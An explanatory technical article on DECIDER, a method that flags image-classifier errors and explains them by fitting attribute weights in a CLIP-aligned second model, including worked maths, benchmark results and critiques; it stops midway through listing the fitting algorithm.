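# Explaining a classifier's errors by ablating and reweighting named concepts to match a reference model's output

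## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

When an image classifier mislabels a picture, it outputs only the wrong label and a confidence score, which don't explain the error. One way to look for the cause is to use a second model that recognises each class by properties a person can name, and find which of those properties it would have to ignore or weigh differently to make the same mistake. For example, suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. The second model compares the photograph with phrases such as "thin whiskers" and "wagging tail" and labels it a cat. A researcher then raises or lowers the influence of each phrase until the second model also outputs "dog" with about the same confidence, and notes which phrases' influence had to change.

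Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) report a case of this kind in *DECIDER* (Debiasing Classifiers to Identify Errors Reliably), which is still the clearest published instance of the idea. Their fit reduced the influence of the concept "Thin Whiskers", and they inferred that the classifier had given too little weight to whiskers when it classified the cat as a dog. DECIDER is mainly a method for flagging pictures that a classifier will probably get wrong, but it also uses the same pair of models to explain errors.

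The task classifier is the model whose errors need explaining. The attribute model computes its class scores from named attributes. The reference model supplies the target probabilities for the fit. In DECIDER, the task classifier is also the reference model, because the aim is to reproduce its mistake.

### Scores, probabilities and the gap between two models

A classifier ends its computation with one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

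$$p(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the task classifier gives the cat photograph a logit of 1.0 for cat and 2.39 for dog. The exponentials of these logits are 2.72 and 10.91, which sum to 13.63. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.20 for cat and 0.80 for dog, which form the model's output distribution. Adding the same amount to both logits would not change the distribution, because it depends only on the difference between them.

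Let the attribute model's output for the same photograph be 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog. The fit needs a single number for how far apart the two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With the task classifier as P and the attribute model as Q, it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664 = 1.363. Swapping P and Q gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146.

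The values differ because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. In the first calculation, the task classifier's 0.8 for dog multiplies a large log-ratio, and the result would grow without limit as the attribute model's probability for dog approached zero. The divergence is zero in both directions when the two distributions are equal, so the choice of direction matters little if the attribute model can match its target exactly. Otherwise, the direction determines which kind of mismatch is penalised less during fitting.

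### Pictures and phrases in one space

An attribute model needs a way to compare a picture with a phrase, and CLIP provides one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. The text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length, so pictures and phrases are points in one space. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the similarity between the embeddings in each matching pair, and lowered it for the more than one billion mismatched pairings in the batch.

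The similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect it.

To classify a picture with CLIP, users embed a text for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and take the cosine between each text's embedding and the picture's. They then multiply the cosines by a scale factor and apply softmax to get probabilities. Without the factor, cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 would give nearly equal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. With a factor of 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed during training, they give 0.993 and 0.007.

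This procedure uses only the class name. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replaced the name with a list of visual descriptors that they obtained from the language model GPT-3, and averaged over the list:

$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, and φ(d,x) measures how well descriptor d fits picture x, based on CLIP similarity. With one of the CLIP models tested, accuracy rose from 58.46 to 62.97 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday object categories, but only from 51.95 to 52.57 percent on a bird-species benchmark.

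For explaining errors, the form of the score matters more than the accuracy, because the score is a sum of readable parts that a person can change. GPT-3's descriptors for "wedding" mostly put the groom in a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added a dashiki and a kimono as alternatives, their classifier recognised many more weddings from outside the Western tradition.

Subramanyam and colleagues build class scores in much the same way, taking either the mean or the largest of a class's attribute similarities. Their attribute model is a separate network trained to map images into CLIP's embedding space.

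A toy version of the cat photograph, with invented similarities, shows what ablation does. The cat class has two attributes, "thin whiskers" at 0.308 and "pointy ears" at 0.236, and the dog class has "wagging tail" at 0.240 and "snout" at 0.260. The means are 0.272 for cat and 0.250 for dog. At a scale factor of 100, the logits are 27.2 and 25.0, and softmax gives cat 0.90. Removing "thin whiskers" and averaging over the remaining attributes lowers the cat logit to 23.6 and leaves the dog logit at 25.0, so the output becomes dog at 0.80. The attribute model now gives the same answer as the task classifier, and the KL divergence has dropped from 1.36 to almost zero.

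Reweighting is a gradual form of ablation in which an attribute keeps part of its influence. With two attributes per class, anyone could find the right weights by trial and error. Subramanyam and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 50 phrases per class for cats and dogs, so they use an optimiser to find the weights that minimise the KL divergence.

### Where the errors come from

Whiskers and ear shape are core attributes of a cat because they define the class. A sofa in the background is a nuisance attribute, which merely occurs with cats in the training data. Ordinary datasets label each picture with one word and don't mark either kind of attribute, so a classifier trained only on those labels can learn to use the sofa to predict "cat".

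Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give this a compact form. They treat a picture x as the product of core features and a set of other attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same between training and use. The problems come from the other two factors.

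A spurious correlation makes the second factor large in the training data, where the attribute and the label tend to occur together, but the correlation is absent at test time. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, the task is to distinguish water birds from land birds, and the background, water or land, usually matches the type of bird. The most common combination of bird and background accounts for 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, and the least common for 56. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, blond hair is similarly correlated with gender.

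Class imbalance affects a classifier's output through the third factor in the formula above. For their cats-and-dogs experiment, Subramanyam and colleagues trained on 5,989 cats and 19,966 dogs and tested on equal numbers. A classifier that had learned those training frequencies would give "dog" a probability of 0.77 for a picture whose other evidence favoured neither animal. No particular attribute causes such an error, but the attribute model can only reweight attributes, so a fit will represent a general bias towards dogs as a change in the weight of whiskers or ears.

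In the remaining cases, the relation between picture and label stays the same but the pictures change. They may be blurred or noisy, as in the benchmark CIFAR100-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They may also come from another domain, such as drawings given to a classifier trained on photographs. The ImageNet classifier in the DECIDER experiments labeled 23.57 percent of sketches correctly.

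Subramanyam and colleagues exclude errors caused by what they call concept shift, a change in a class's core attributes. If telephones lose their dials and handsets, a list of attributes written for the old ones no longer describes the class. The attribute model would then be wrong whether or not the task classifier was, so a disagreement between them would not show which had failed.

### Faithful, plausible, and fidelity

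On the project page for *DECIDER*, the researchers propose using the explanations to choose further training pictures that show the attributes the classifier overlooked. This advice is good only if the classifier did overlook them, so it depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information.

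Training can improve a classifier's explanations without improving its behaviour much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in one corner. Some training objectives pushed the model's explanation, a map of the regions that influence its output, onto the garment. The share of the map that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points.

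Fidelity applies when the explanation is itself a model that makes predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as the degree to which those predictions match the original model's, measured as an accuracy score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this comparison of outputs as a metric called "output faithfulness". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that other researchers use fidelity as a synonym for faithfulness, and Dembinsky and colleagues do the same. Treating the two words as synonyms hides a difference that a small example can show.

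Suppose a classifier uses only the background of a picture, outputting cat for a sofa and dog for a lawn. The test set has 100 cats on sofas, all with visible whiskers, and 100 dogs on lawns, none with visible whiskers. An explanation model outputs cat if whiskers are visible and dog otherwise. It agrees with the classifier on all 200 pictures, so its fidelity on this set is perfect. Most people would also find it plausible, but it is false because the classifier doesn't use whiskers. The two models would disagree on a picture of a cat with visible whiskers on a lawn, but the test set doesn't include one.

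In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the same point about models that predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model that predicts from race could closely reproduce the original model's outputs and still misdescribe how the original computes them.

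Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the premise that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg state this premise without endorsing it, and the example of the sofa and the lawn contradicts it. Fidelity is more useful for ruling explanations out, since an explanation model is wrong in some way if its predictions differ from the original's. In the cat photograph example, the attribute model was fitted to reproduce the score of 0.80 for dog, so matching that score is weak evidence that its explanation is faithful.

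### The procedure in order

1. For each class, list attributes that a person can name and see in a picture.
2. Build an attribute model that turns similarities to those attributes into class scores.
3. Find inputs that the task classifier gets wrong and the attribute model gets right.
4. Start all the attributes at the same weight, then adjust the weights to bring the attribute model's output distribution as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the task classifier's.
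5. Compare the fitted weights with the starting ones, and treat the attributes that lost weight as candidates for what the task classifier neglected.
6. Test the candidates on the task classifier itself, for instance by editing the whiskers out of the picture and running it again. Subramanyam and colleagues stop before this step and offer example images instead.

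## Choosing the attributes and building the model that uses them

A fit can only change the weights of attributes on the list, so the list limits every explanation. Subramanyam and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate their list, requesting a fixed number of distinct two-word phrases about how each class looks. They asked for 25 phrases per class for CelebA, 30 for PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories), 50 for CIFAR100 and for cats and dogs, and 100 for Waterbirds, ImageNet and DomainNet (345 categories in six visual styles). That makes 200 phrases for the two classes of Waterbirds and 100,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, which is too many to check by hand.

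The wording of the prompts influenced which attributes GPT-3 listed. For Waterbirds, Subramanyam and colleagues suggested feet, beaks, wings, plumage and body shape, which directed GPT-3 to the bird rather than the scenery. For PACS, they ruled out colours, presumably because a pencil sketch has none. For CelebA, they asked for the characteristics of a "hair person" of each class, such as a blond one, rather than of the hair itself, so GPT-3 could also list faces or clothes. They treat every listed attribute as core, but only the prompt keeps nuisance attributes off the lists.

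### From early features to class scores

Their attribute model is a second neural network, the Prior Induced Model (PIM), with nearly the same architecture as the task classifier. Most of their task classifiers are ResNets, which process an image in four successive blocks of layers. PIM takes the output of the task classifier's first block and passes it through its own blocks 2 to 4 and a final layer that produces an embedding *z* in CLIP's space instead of class logits. The two models therefore share only their earliest features, such as edges and textures. An affine map from the task classifier's final features into CLIP's space would preserve much more of what that classifier computes, including its biases.

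CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed, turns each phrase *k* of class *c* into an embedding. PIM's logit for the class is either the mean or the maximum of the cosines between the picture's embedding and those of the phrases:

$$\omega_k^c = \cos(z, e_k^c), \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k^c \quad\text{or}\quad z_c = \max_k \omega_k^c$$

Softmax then turns the cosines into probabilities. Subramanyam and colleagues mention no scale factor for the cosines, but anyone rebuilding PIM will probably need one, because without it PIM couldn't give any class a probability above 0.88 with two classes or 0.07 with a hundred.

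Training starts from weights learned on ImageNet and runs for 200 passes through the task's training pictures. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that PIM assigns to the correct class. Two augmentations, each applied to a batch with probability 0.2, make the pictures harder to classify. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels, and AugMix blends several distorted copies of the same picture.

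Subramanyam and colleagues also weight PIM's training loss according to which of the two models gets each picture right. A picture that the task classifier gets right and PIM gets wrong counts 2.0 times as much as usual, and one that both get wrong counts 1.5 times as much. The larger weight discourages PIM from making errors on pictures the task classifier gets right, so the remaining disagreements should fall mostly on the task classifier's errors. This helps with flagging errors, but it makes PIM's training depend on the task classifier's results, so PIM is not an independent second opinion.

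### What training teaches PIM about each attribute

No label in this training records whether a particular cat's whiskers are visible, and the effect of that omission depends on the aggregation. With the mean, the class logit can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(z,e_k^c) = \frac{z}{\|z\|}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e_k^c}{\|e_k^c\|}\right)$$

The bracket is a fixed vector, the average direction of the class's phrases. PIM learns to move pictures of cats towards that vector, and any other list of phrases with the same average would train the same network. The later fit depends on the individual cosines, but PIM was not trained to get the differences between them right.

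With the maximum, the loss for each picture depends only on the best-matching phrase of each class. PIM can then learn to match different cats to different phrases, but the loss does not depend on whether the best-matching phrase describes something in the picture. PIM does not use CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions what people tend to call whiskers, so what PIM scores as "thin whiskers" could be any visual pattern that helps to separate cats from dogs.

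Subramanyam and colleagues tested PIM's class predictions but not its scores for single attributes. One could check these by marking by hand whether the whiskers are visible in a few hundred cat pictures, and seeing whether the "thin whiskers" score is higher when they are. If it isn't, a change in that attribute's weight is weak evidence about whiskers. As a further control, one could replace the phrases with random words.

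### The disagreement score

DECIDER flags a picture when the two models' outputs differ too much. The measure is again a cross-entropy, this time between the models:

$$s(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln q(c \mid x)$$

Here *p* is the task classifier's distribution and *q* is that of PIM, the attribute model. For the cat photograph, the task classifier gave 0.20 for cat and 0.80 for dog, and PIM gave 0.90 and 0.10. The score is −(0.2 ln 0.9 + 0.8 ln 0.1) = 0.021 + 1.842 = 1.863.

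The paper is inconsistent about this score in two places. Subramanyam and colleagues call PIM the reference distribution, but their formula takes the expectation under *p*, the task classifier's distribution. Taking it under PIM instead would give a score of 1.471. Their threshold rule also declares a failure when the score is *below* the threshold, but cross-entropy rises as the models' predictions diverge, so the rule works only if the score's sign is flipped. They mention flipping the sign of two of the scores they compare DECIDER with, but not of their own. The conference version has the same formula and wording.

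Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of *p*, which is high when the task classifier is unsure, and the KL divergence from *p* to *q*, which measures its disagreement with PIM. For the cat photograph these are 0.500 and 1.363. Entropy alone is one of the simple scores in the comparison, so DECIDER's score as printed is that baseline plus the KL divergence. If both models gave cat and dog 0.50 each, the score would be 0.693 although they agreed completely. A flagged picture may therefore have no gap between the models to explain, and checking the KL divergence separately would show this.

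Subramanyam and colleagues set the threshold on a held-out set of labelled pictures, so that the share of pictures that pass equals the task classifier's accuracy on that set. For example, if the classifier is right on 75 percent of them, the detector flags the 25 percent with the most disagreement. They then use the same threshold for new pictures.

### How well the disagreement finds errors

The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers, except for CelebA, which used a ResNet-50. Subramanyam and colleagues report failure recall, the share of errors that the detector flags, and success recall, the share of correct predictions that it does not flag. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the two. It is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for random flagging, and it remains meaningful when errors are rare.

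They compared DECIDER with three scores that need only the task classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. The table gives the MCC for the best of these three and for both versions of DECIDER.

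| Test set | Best simple score | DECIDER, mean | DECIDER, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 0.51 (entropy) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR100-C, severity 4 | 0.38 (entropy) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Waterbirds | 0.28 (entropy) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| CelebA | 0.37 (energy) | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 0.34 (energy) | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Per 1,000 Waterbirds test pictures, the task classifier makes about 249 errors. The maximum version of DECIDER flags 151 of them, along with 107 correct predictions. Entropy flags 122 errors and 148 correct predictions. On Waterbirds, CelebA and Cats vs Dogs, DECIDER also does better than using the disagreement among five copies of the task classifier with different random seeds.

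Some of DECIDER's lead may come from the placement of the threshold rather than from the score. On a task with two classes, entropy always falls as the larger probability rises, so maximum softmax probability and entropy rank pictures in the same order and should flag the same ones under the same threshold rule. But their reported MCCs on Waterbirds are 0.24 and 0.28, so a difference of 0.04 can arise from the placement of the threshold alone. DECIDER's leads on Waterbirds and Cats vs Dogs are several times larger than that, but its leads on the two CIFAR sets are smaller.

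Subramanyam and colleagues used the maximum version to explain errors, but on CelebA that version detected errors barely better than the energy score did. Their example of a hair-colour error, in which the fit reduced "Browning Tresses" and "Red Highlights", comes from CelebA. The model behind that explanation therefore disagreed with the task classifier in a way that was only a weak sign of error.

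A threshold chosen on one kind of picture can also fail on another. When Subramanyam and colleagues trained both models on the sketches in PACS and tested them on photographs, the maximum version flagged 98.5 percent of the errors but also 88.5 percent of the correct predictions. For DomainNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes, they report only failure recall, which would be 1.00 for a detector that flagged every picture. On ImageNet-Sketch it was 0.95, against 0.90 for the best simple score.

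### Error detection in 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2024, and later work gives reason to be cautious about large gains over simple scores. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing methods, including maximum softmax probability, on corrupted and naturally shifted versions of ImageNet. Only one of the other 18 beat maximum softmax probability on two of the three networks in their main table, and none did on the third, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. Their own method adds a distance between a picture's internal features and those of correctly classified training pictures. It raised the chance of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one from 85.37 to 85.45 percent on ViT-B/16, and from 83.18 to 84.06 percent on the weakest of the three networks.

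Shin and Kim attribute the small gains to the fact that most distances between features measure how well the classes separate, which the softmax confidence already reflects. Their method also misses pictures whose features in the classifier resemble those of typical members of the wrong class. A second network such as PIM could in principle catch some of these, since it recomputes everything after the first block. Shin and Kim's comparison did not include DECIDER, so it neither confirms nor refutes DECIDER's results.

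Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or similarly changed. Across 201 evaluations, this check was worse than maximum softmax probability at detecting errors on unaltered images for every model family, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. It helped with noisy images and with images altered to fool the classifier, but the gain under noise did not carry over to other kinds of shift. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared softmax confidence, entropy and a combined score in a small CIFAR-10 test with a single training run, and the differences were too small to interpret.

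DECIDER's results fit this pattern only in part. On CIFAR100, which has no planted bias, its lead over entropy was 0.015. Its leads on Waterbirds and Cats vs Dogs were much larger. A spurious correlation or class imbalance can make a classifier confidently wrong in a systematic way, and a second model that doesn't share the flaw then helps more. But DECIDER also had large leads on PACS, which has seven classes and no planted bias. When Subramanyam and colleagues trained and tested both models on art paintings, the maximum version had an MCC of 0.85, against 0.46 for the best simple score.

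Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluated detecting errors together with detecting pictures that belong to none of the classes, and found two separate scores more reliable than one. Several groups used vision-language models such as CLIP. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, used such a model to avoid training a detector from scratch. *ViLU* (2025) learns to predict when CLIP's zero-shot classifications are wrong, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) combines a picture's similarity to texts with its similarity to other pictures.

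Among these, *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) is the most similar to DECIDER. It ranks named concepts by how strongly a vision-language model responds to them. A model that recognises a camel should also respond to "humps on back" and "shaggy coat", and strong responses to the concepts of several unrelated classes suggest an error. These concept scores come from the model whose errors are being detected, whereas DECIDER takes them from a second model and so needs an additional argument that the two models' evidence corresponds.

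### What lowers the detection score

Subramanyam and colleagues varied how they built PIM to see which parts mattered. On Waterbirds, adding five randomly chosen attributes of the other class to each list and retraining PIM lowered the MCC from 0.46 to 0.34. Removing five attributes from each list instead lowered it to 0.33. Both scores are still above the 0.28 obtained with entropy, and the researchers conclude that DECIDER tolerates imperfect lists.

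The drop is surprisingly large for such small changes when they had requested 100 phrases per class. They report no repeated training runs, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs. Either possibility is a problem for explanations. If five phrases matter this much, the explanation depends on which phrases GPT-3 happened to write. If the variation comes from retraining, two runs with the same list may explain the same error differently.

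The phrases added in this experiment were core attributes of the wrong class, such as a land bird's beak on the list for water birds, though the table labels them nuisance attributes. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a list includes backgrounds.

Replacing PIM with CLIP made the detector almost useless. The MCC was −0.01 when CLIP used class names and 0.02 when it used the same attributes as PIM, compared with 0.46 for PIM. Subramanyam and colleagues attribute this to differences between CLIP's visual features and the task classifier's, which would make the two models disagree for reasons unrelated to errors. The result also shows that GPT-3's phrases and CLIP's pretraining aren't enough, and that the detector needs PIM to be trained on the task using the task classifier's features.

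Features from later layers made detection worse. For a ViT-B-16 classifier on Waterbirds, the maximum version had an MCC of 0.42 with features from the first layer and 0.30 with features from the ninth. The mean version fell from 0.34 to 0.16, slightly below the energy score's 0.17. Subramanyam and colleagues take this as a sign that early layers carry less of the classifier's bias. But using early features weakens the explanation, because PIM then replaces the later layers, where they think the bias is.

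The augmentations mattered most after the replacement of PIM. Removing CutMix and AugMix lowered the MCC on CIFAR100 from 0.53 to 0.27, about half of entropy's score on that dataset.

### Whether the second model is "debiased"

Subramanyam and colleagues call PIM a debiased version of the task classifier, or an "enhanced" version in the conference abstract. They argue that a classifier trained on a bare label such as "dog" can learn an overly simple rule, and that aligning its features with a list of core attributes gives it something better to learn. The explanation step relies on PIM being debiased, since a reduced weight for whiskers suggests neglect by the task classifier only if PIM used whiskers properly.

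Across four datasets, PIM was substantially more accurate than the task classifier only on Waterbirds, where it classified 82.1 percent of the pictures correctly, against 75.1 percent. This gain is consistent with PIM relying less on the background. PIM was slightly less accurate than the task classifier on CIFAR-100-C (31.3 against 31.8 percent) and ImageNet-Sketch (22.5 against 23.6 percent). When both models were trained on the realistic pictures in DomainNet, PIM was less accurate on clip art (30.1 against 33.1 percent) and slightly more accurate on sketches, paintings and infographics.

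Something other than PIM's attributes may also explain that improvement. PIM started from ImageNet weights and was trained with CutMix and AugMix, while the listed training settings for the task classifier include neither augmentation and give no starting weights. PIM was not compared with a second network that had the same starting weights, augmentations and loss weights, but used ordinary class labels in place of the phrases. If that network also reached 82 percent, the attributes would not explain the gain.

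PIM's training doesn't prevent it from using the background either. It learns from the same Waterbirds pictures, in which most water birds appear over water. Moving every picture that contains water towards the phrases for water birds would lower the training loss, even though none of those phrases mentions water. A direct test would compare the two models on the uncommon combinations, water birds on land and land birds on water, which overall accuracy doesn't show separately.

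Subramanyam and colleagues respond to the low accuracies by noting that failure recall stayed above the baselines in all these tests, and they infer that PIM still separates core from nuisance attributes. But a second model can expose a classifier's errors simply by making different ones. Successful detection is evidence that PIM differs usefully from the task classifier, but it doesn't show whether PIM makes better use of core attributes such as whiskers and beaks.

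### When both models are wrong

The two models' accuracies limit how many errors the method can explain. On CIFAR-100-C, the task classifier is wrong on 68.2 percent of the pictures, and PIM is right on only 31.3 percent of all pictures. Even if all of PIM's correct answers were on pictures the task classifier gets wrong, PIM would be right on only 46 percent of those errors. On ImageNet-Sketch, the limit is 29 percent. On Waterbirds, the accuracies imply that PIM is right on at least 28 percent of the task classifier's errors and could be right on all of them.

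Suppose a picture shows a cat, the task classifier outputs "dog" and the attribute model outputs "fox". Fitting will still produce weights that turn "fox" into "dog", perhaps by reducing "bushy tail". Because both labels are wrong, those weights don't identify what the task classifier would have needed to recognise the cat.

If both models wrongly output "dog" with similar confidence, there is almost nothing to fit, so the weights stay near their starting values. A reader could mistake this for a sign that the task classifier neglected nothing. The two errors may well have the same cause, such as a background both models learned to associate with dogs. The detector also tends to miss these errors because it depends on disagreement. With only two classes, the models always output the same class when both are wrong.

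In the reverse case, where the task classifier is right and the attribute model is wrong, the fit changes the attribute model's wrong answer to the right one. Someone without the true label could mistake the result for an explanation of a task classifier error that never happened. A person should therefore label a flagged picture before anyone explains it, and explanations based on neglected attributes should be limited to pictures that the attribute model classifies correctly.

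### Choosing a list in practice

A useful list includes nuisance attributes as well as core ones. If a Waterbirds classifier relies on water but the list describes only birds, the fit can only attribute that reliance to bird features such as beaks and feathers. Likely nuisance attributes include the background, lighting, image style, nearby objects and, for portraits, gender and age. Each needs a separate weight for each class. If a phrase such as "open water" appeared in two lists of equal length with one shared weight, it would add the same amount to both logits and leave the probabilities unchanged.

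It is safer to leave these phrases out of the attribute model's training and add them for the fit with a starting weight of zero. The original predictions then stay the same until the fit raises a weight, and training doesn't push the model to classify birds by their surroundings. But a model that never trained on "open water" may not score it sensibly. Waterbirds records the background of each picture, so before relying on the score, a researcher can check whether it is higher for pictures with water.

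Long attribute lists need grouping because removing a single phrase may barely change the score. In the two-attribute example, removing "thin whiskers" lowered the cat logit by 3.6 and reversed the prediction. If the cat class had 50 phrases with the same mean of 0.272, removing the one with a similarity of 0.308 would lower the logit by only about 0.07. If the score is the maximum similarity instead of the mean, the next-best phrase sets the score after the removal, and if that phrase is "long whiskers", the score hardly changes. In both cases the fit has to spread its changes over many phrases, and the choice between near-synonyms can be almost arbitrary.

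Merging near-synonyms into concept groups, each with one weight, reduces the problem. It also keeps a feature from counting more just because GPT-3 described it in more phrases. If 20 of the 50 cat phrases describe fur and two describe whiskers, the mean gives fur 40 percent of the class score and whiskers 4 percent. The cosines between the phrases' text embeddings can suggest the groups, but a person should check them, because opposites such as "short fur" and "long fur" may have similar embeddings. If the class score is the maximum instead of the mean, each class should have about the same number of groups, since a class with more groups has more chances to produce a high score.

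The list, the groups and the exact prompt should be final before anyone looks at the errors. A researcher who has just seen a cat with faint whiskers labelled "dog" can easily add three phrases about whiskers. The fit may then reduce one of them and appear to confirm the guess. GPT-3 may return different phrases for the same prompt, so the raw output is worth saving. If the errors reveal a missing attribute, the researcher can add it and run the fit on errors that weren't used to revise the list.

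## Fitting the weights

Subramanyam and colleagues start with equal weights within a batch of pictures, then adjust "a group of weights corresponding to each attribute across all classes" to minimise the KL divergence.

In their diagram of the method, Subramanyam and colleagues give each class its own weights, although that wording could mean that all classes share one weight per attribute. The weights multiply the class's similarities before the aggregation. Separate weights also make more sense with separate lists, because the seventh phrase on the cat list is unrelated to the seventh on the dog list. The diagram also gives the direction of the divergence, with the task classifier's distribution first and PIM's second.

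Subramanyam and colleagues name no optimiser, penalty, constraint or stopping rule for the fit. They also don't say whether the pictures in a batch share one set of weights, or whether a weighted mean divides by the number of attributes or by the sum of the weights. The official record of the code they released in September 2024 lists functions for training classifiers, debiasing them and evaluating failure detection, but none for the explanation step. Anyone rebuilding the fit has to decide these details, and the choices affect which attributes appear neglected.

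### The objective under mean aggregation

Let *p* be the reference model's distribution for one picture, ω the similarity between the picture and attribute *k* of class *c*, *K* the number of attributes per class and *T* the scale factor. With weights *w*, the attribute model's logits and probabilities are

$$z_c(w)=\frac{T}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^c\,\omega_k^c, \qquad q_c(w)=\frac{e^{z_c(w)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(w)}}$$

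When every weight is 1, this is the attribute model's original output. The fit minimises

$$L(w)=D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_w)=\sum_c p_c\ln p_c-\sum_c p_c\,z_c(w)+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j(w)}$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the weights, so minimising L also minimises the cross-entropy that DECIDER uses to flag the picture.

To see how each weight should change, take the derivative of L with respect to one logit. The second term contributes −p_c and the third contributes q_c. Raising a weight by a small amount raises its class's logit by (T/K)ω times that amount, so the chain rule gives

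$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c}=\frac{T}{K}\,\omega_k^c\,(q_c-p_c)$$

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of this quantity from each weight. If the attribute model gives "cat" a higher probability than the task classifier does, the weight of every cat attribute with a positive similarity decreases. With two classes, the weights of the dog attributes increase at the same time.

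The problem is convex, which means that the loss at the midpoint between any two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of the losses at those settings. The first term of L is constant and the second is linear in the weights. The third is convex because its second derivative along any direction *u* in the space of logits is a variance,

$$\sum_c q_c u_c^2-\Big(\sum_c q_c u_c\Big)^2\ \ge 0$$

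Because the loss is convex, it has no local minima worse than the global minimum, so gradient descent with a small enough step approaches the lowest possible loss. Many different sets of weights may still fit equally well.

Reversing the divergence removes the guarantee because the loss is no longer convex. With two classes, D_KL(q‖p) never exceeds the larger of −ln p₁ and −ln p₂, however far apart the logits are, and a convex function with an upper bound must be constant. The reversed loss is also nearly flat when the attribute model is confident. If the task classifier gives "cat" 0.2 and the attribute model gives it 0.999, the derivative with respect to the cat logit is 0.799 for the divergence that Subramanyam and colleagues chose and 0.008 for the reversed one.

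The direction of the KL divergence also affects the result when no weights can match every target. Suppose two pictures have identical attribute similarities, but the task classifier gives "dog" 0.98 for one and 0.50 for the other. The attribute model has to give both the same probability. Minimising D_KL(p‖q) makes it 0.74, the average of the two targets, and minimising D_KL(q‖p) makes it 0.875.

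All of this assumes that the mean divides by K. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would replace ω in the gradient with the difference between ω and the class's weighted average similarity. Attributes below that average would then gain weight while the class lost probability. The logit would also no longer be linear in the weights, so the proof of convexity would fail. The divisor also changes the effect of an ablation. Removing "thin whiskers" from a list of 50 phrases lowered the cat logit by only 0.07 when the mean divided by the remaining 49, but would lower it by 0.62 if the mean still divided by 50.

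### The algorithm

1. Freeze both models. For each picture in the batch, store the task classifier's probabilities and all the attribute similarities.
2. Set every weight to 1 and check that the formula reproduces the attribute model's own output.
3. Compute the weighted logits and apply softmax to get q for each picture.
4. Average the KL divergence over the batch. Stop if it is below a chosen tolerance or no longer falling.
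5. Compute the gradient for each weight and average it over the batch.
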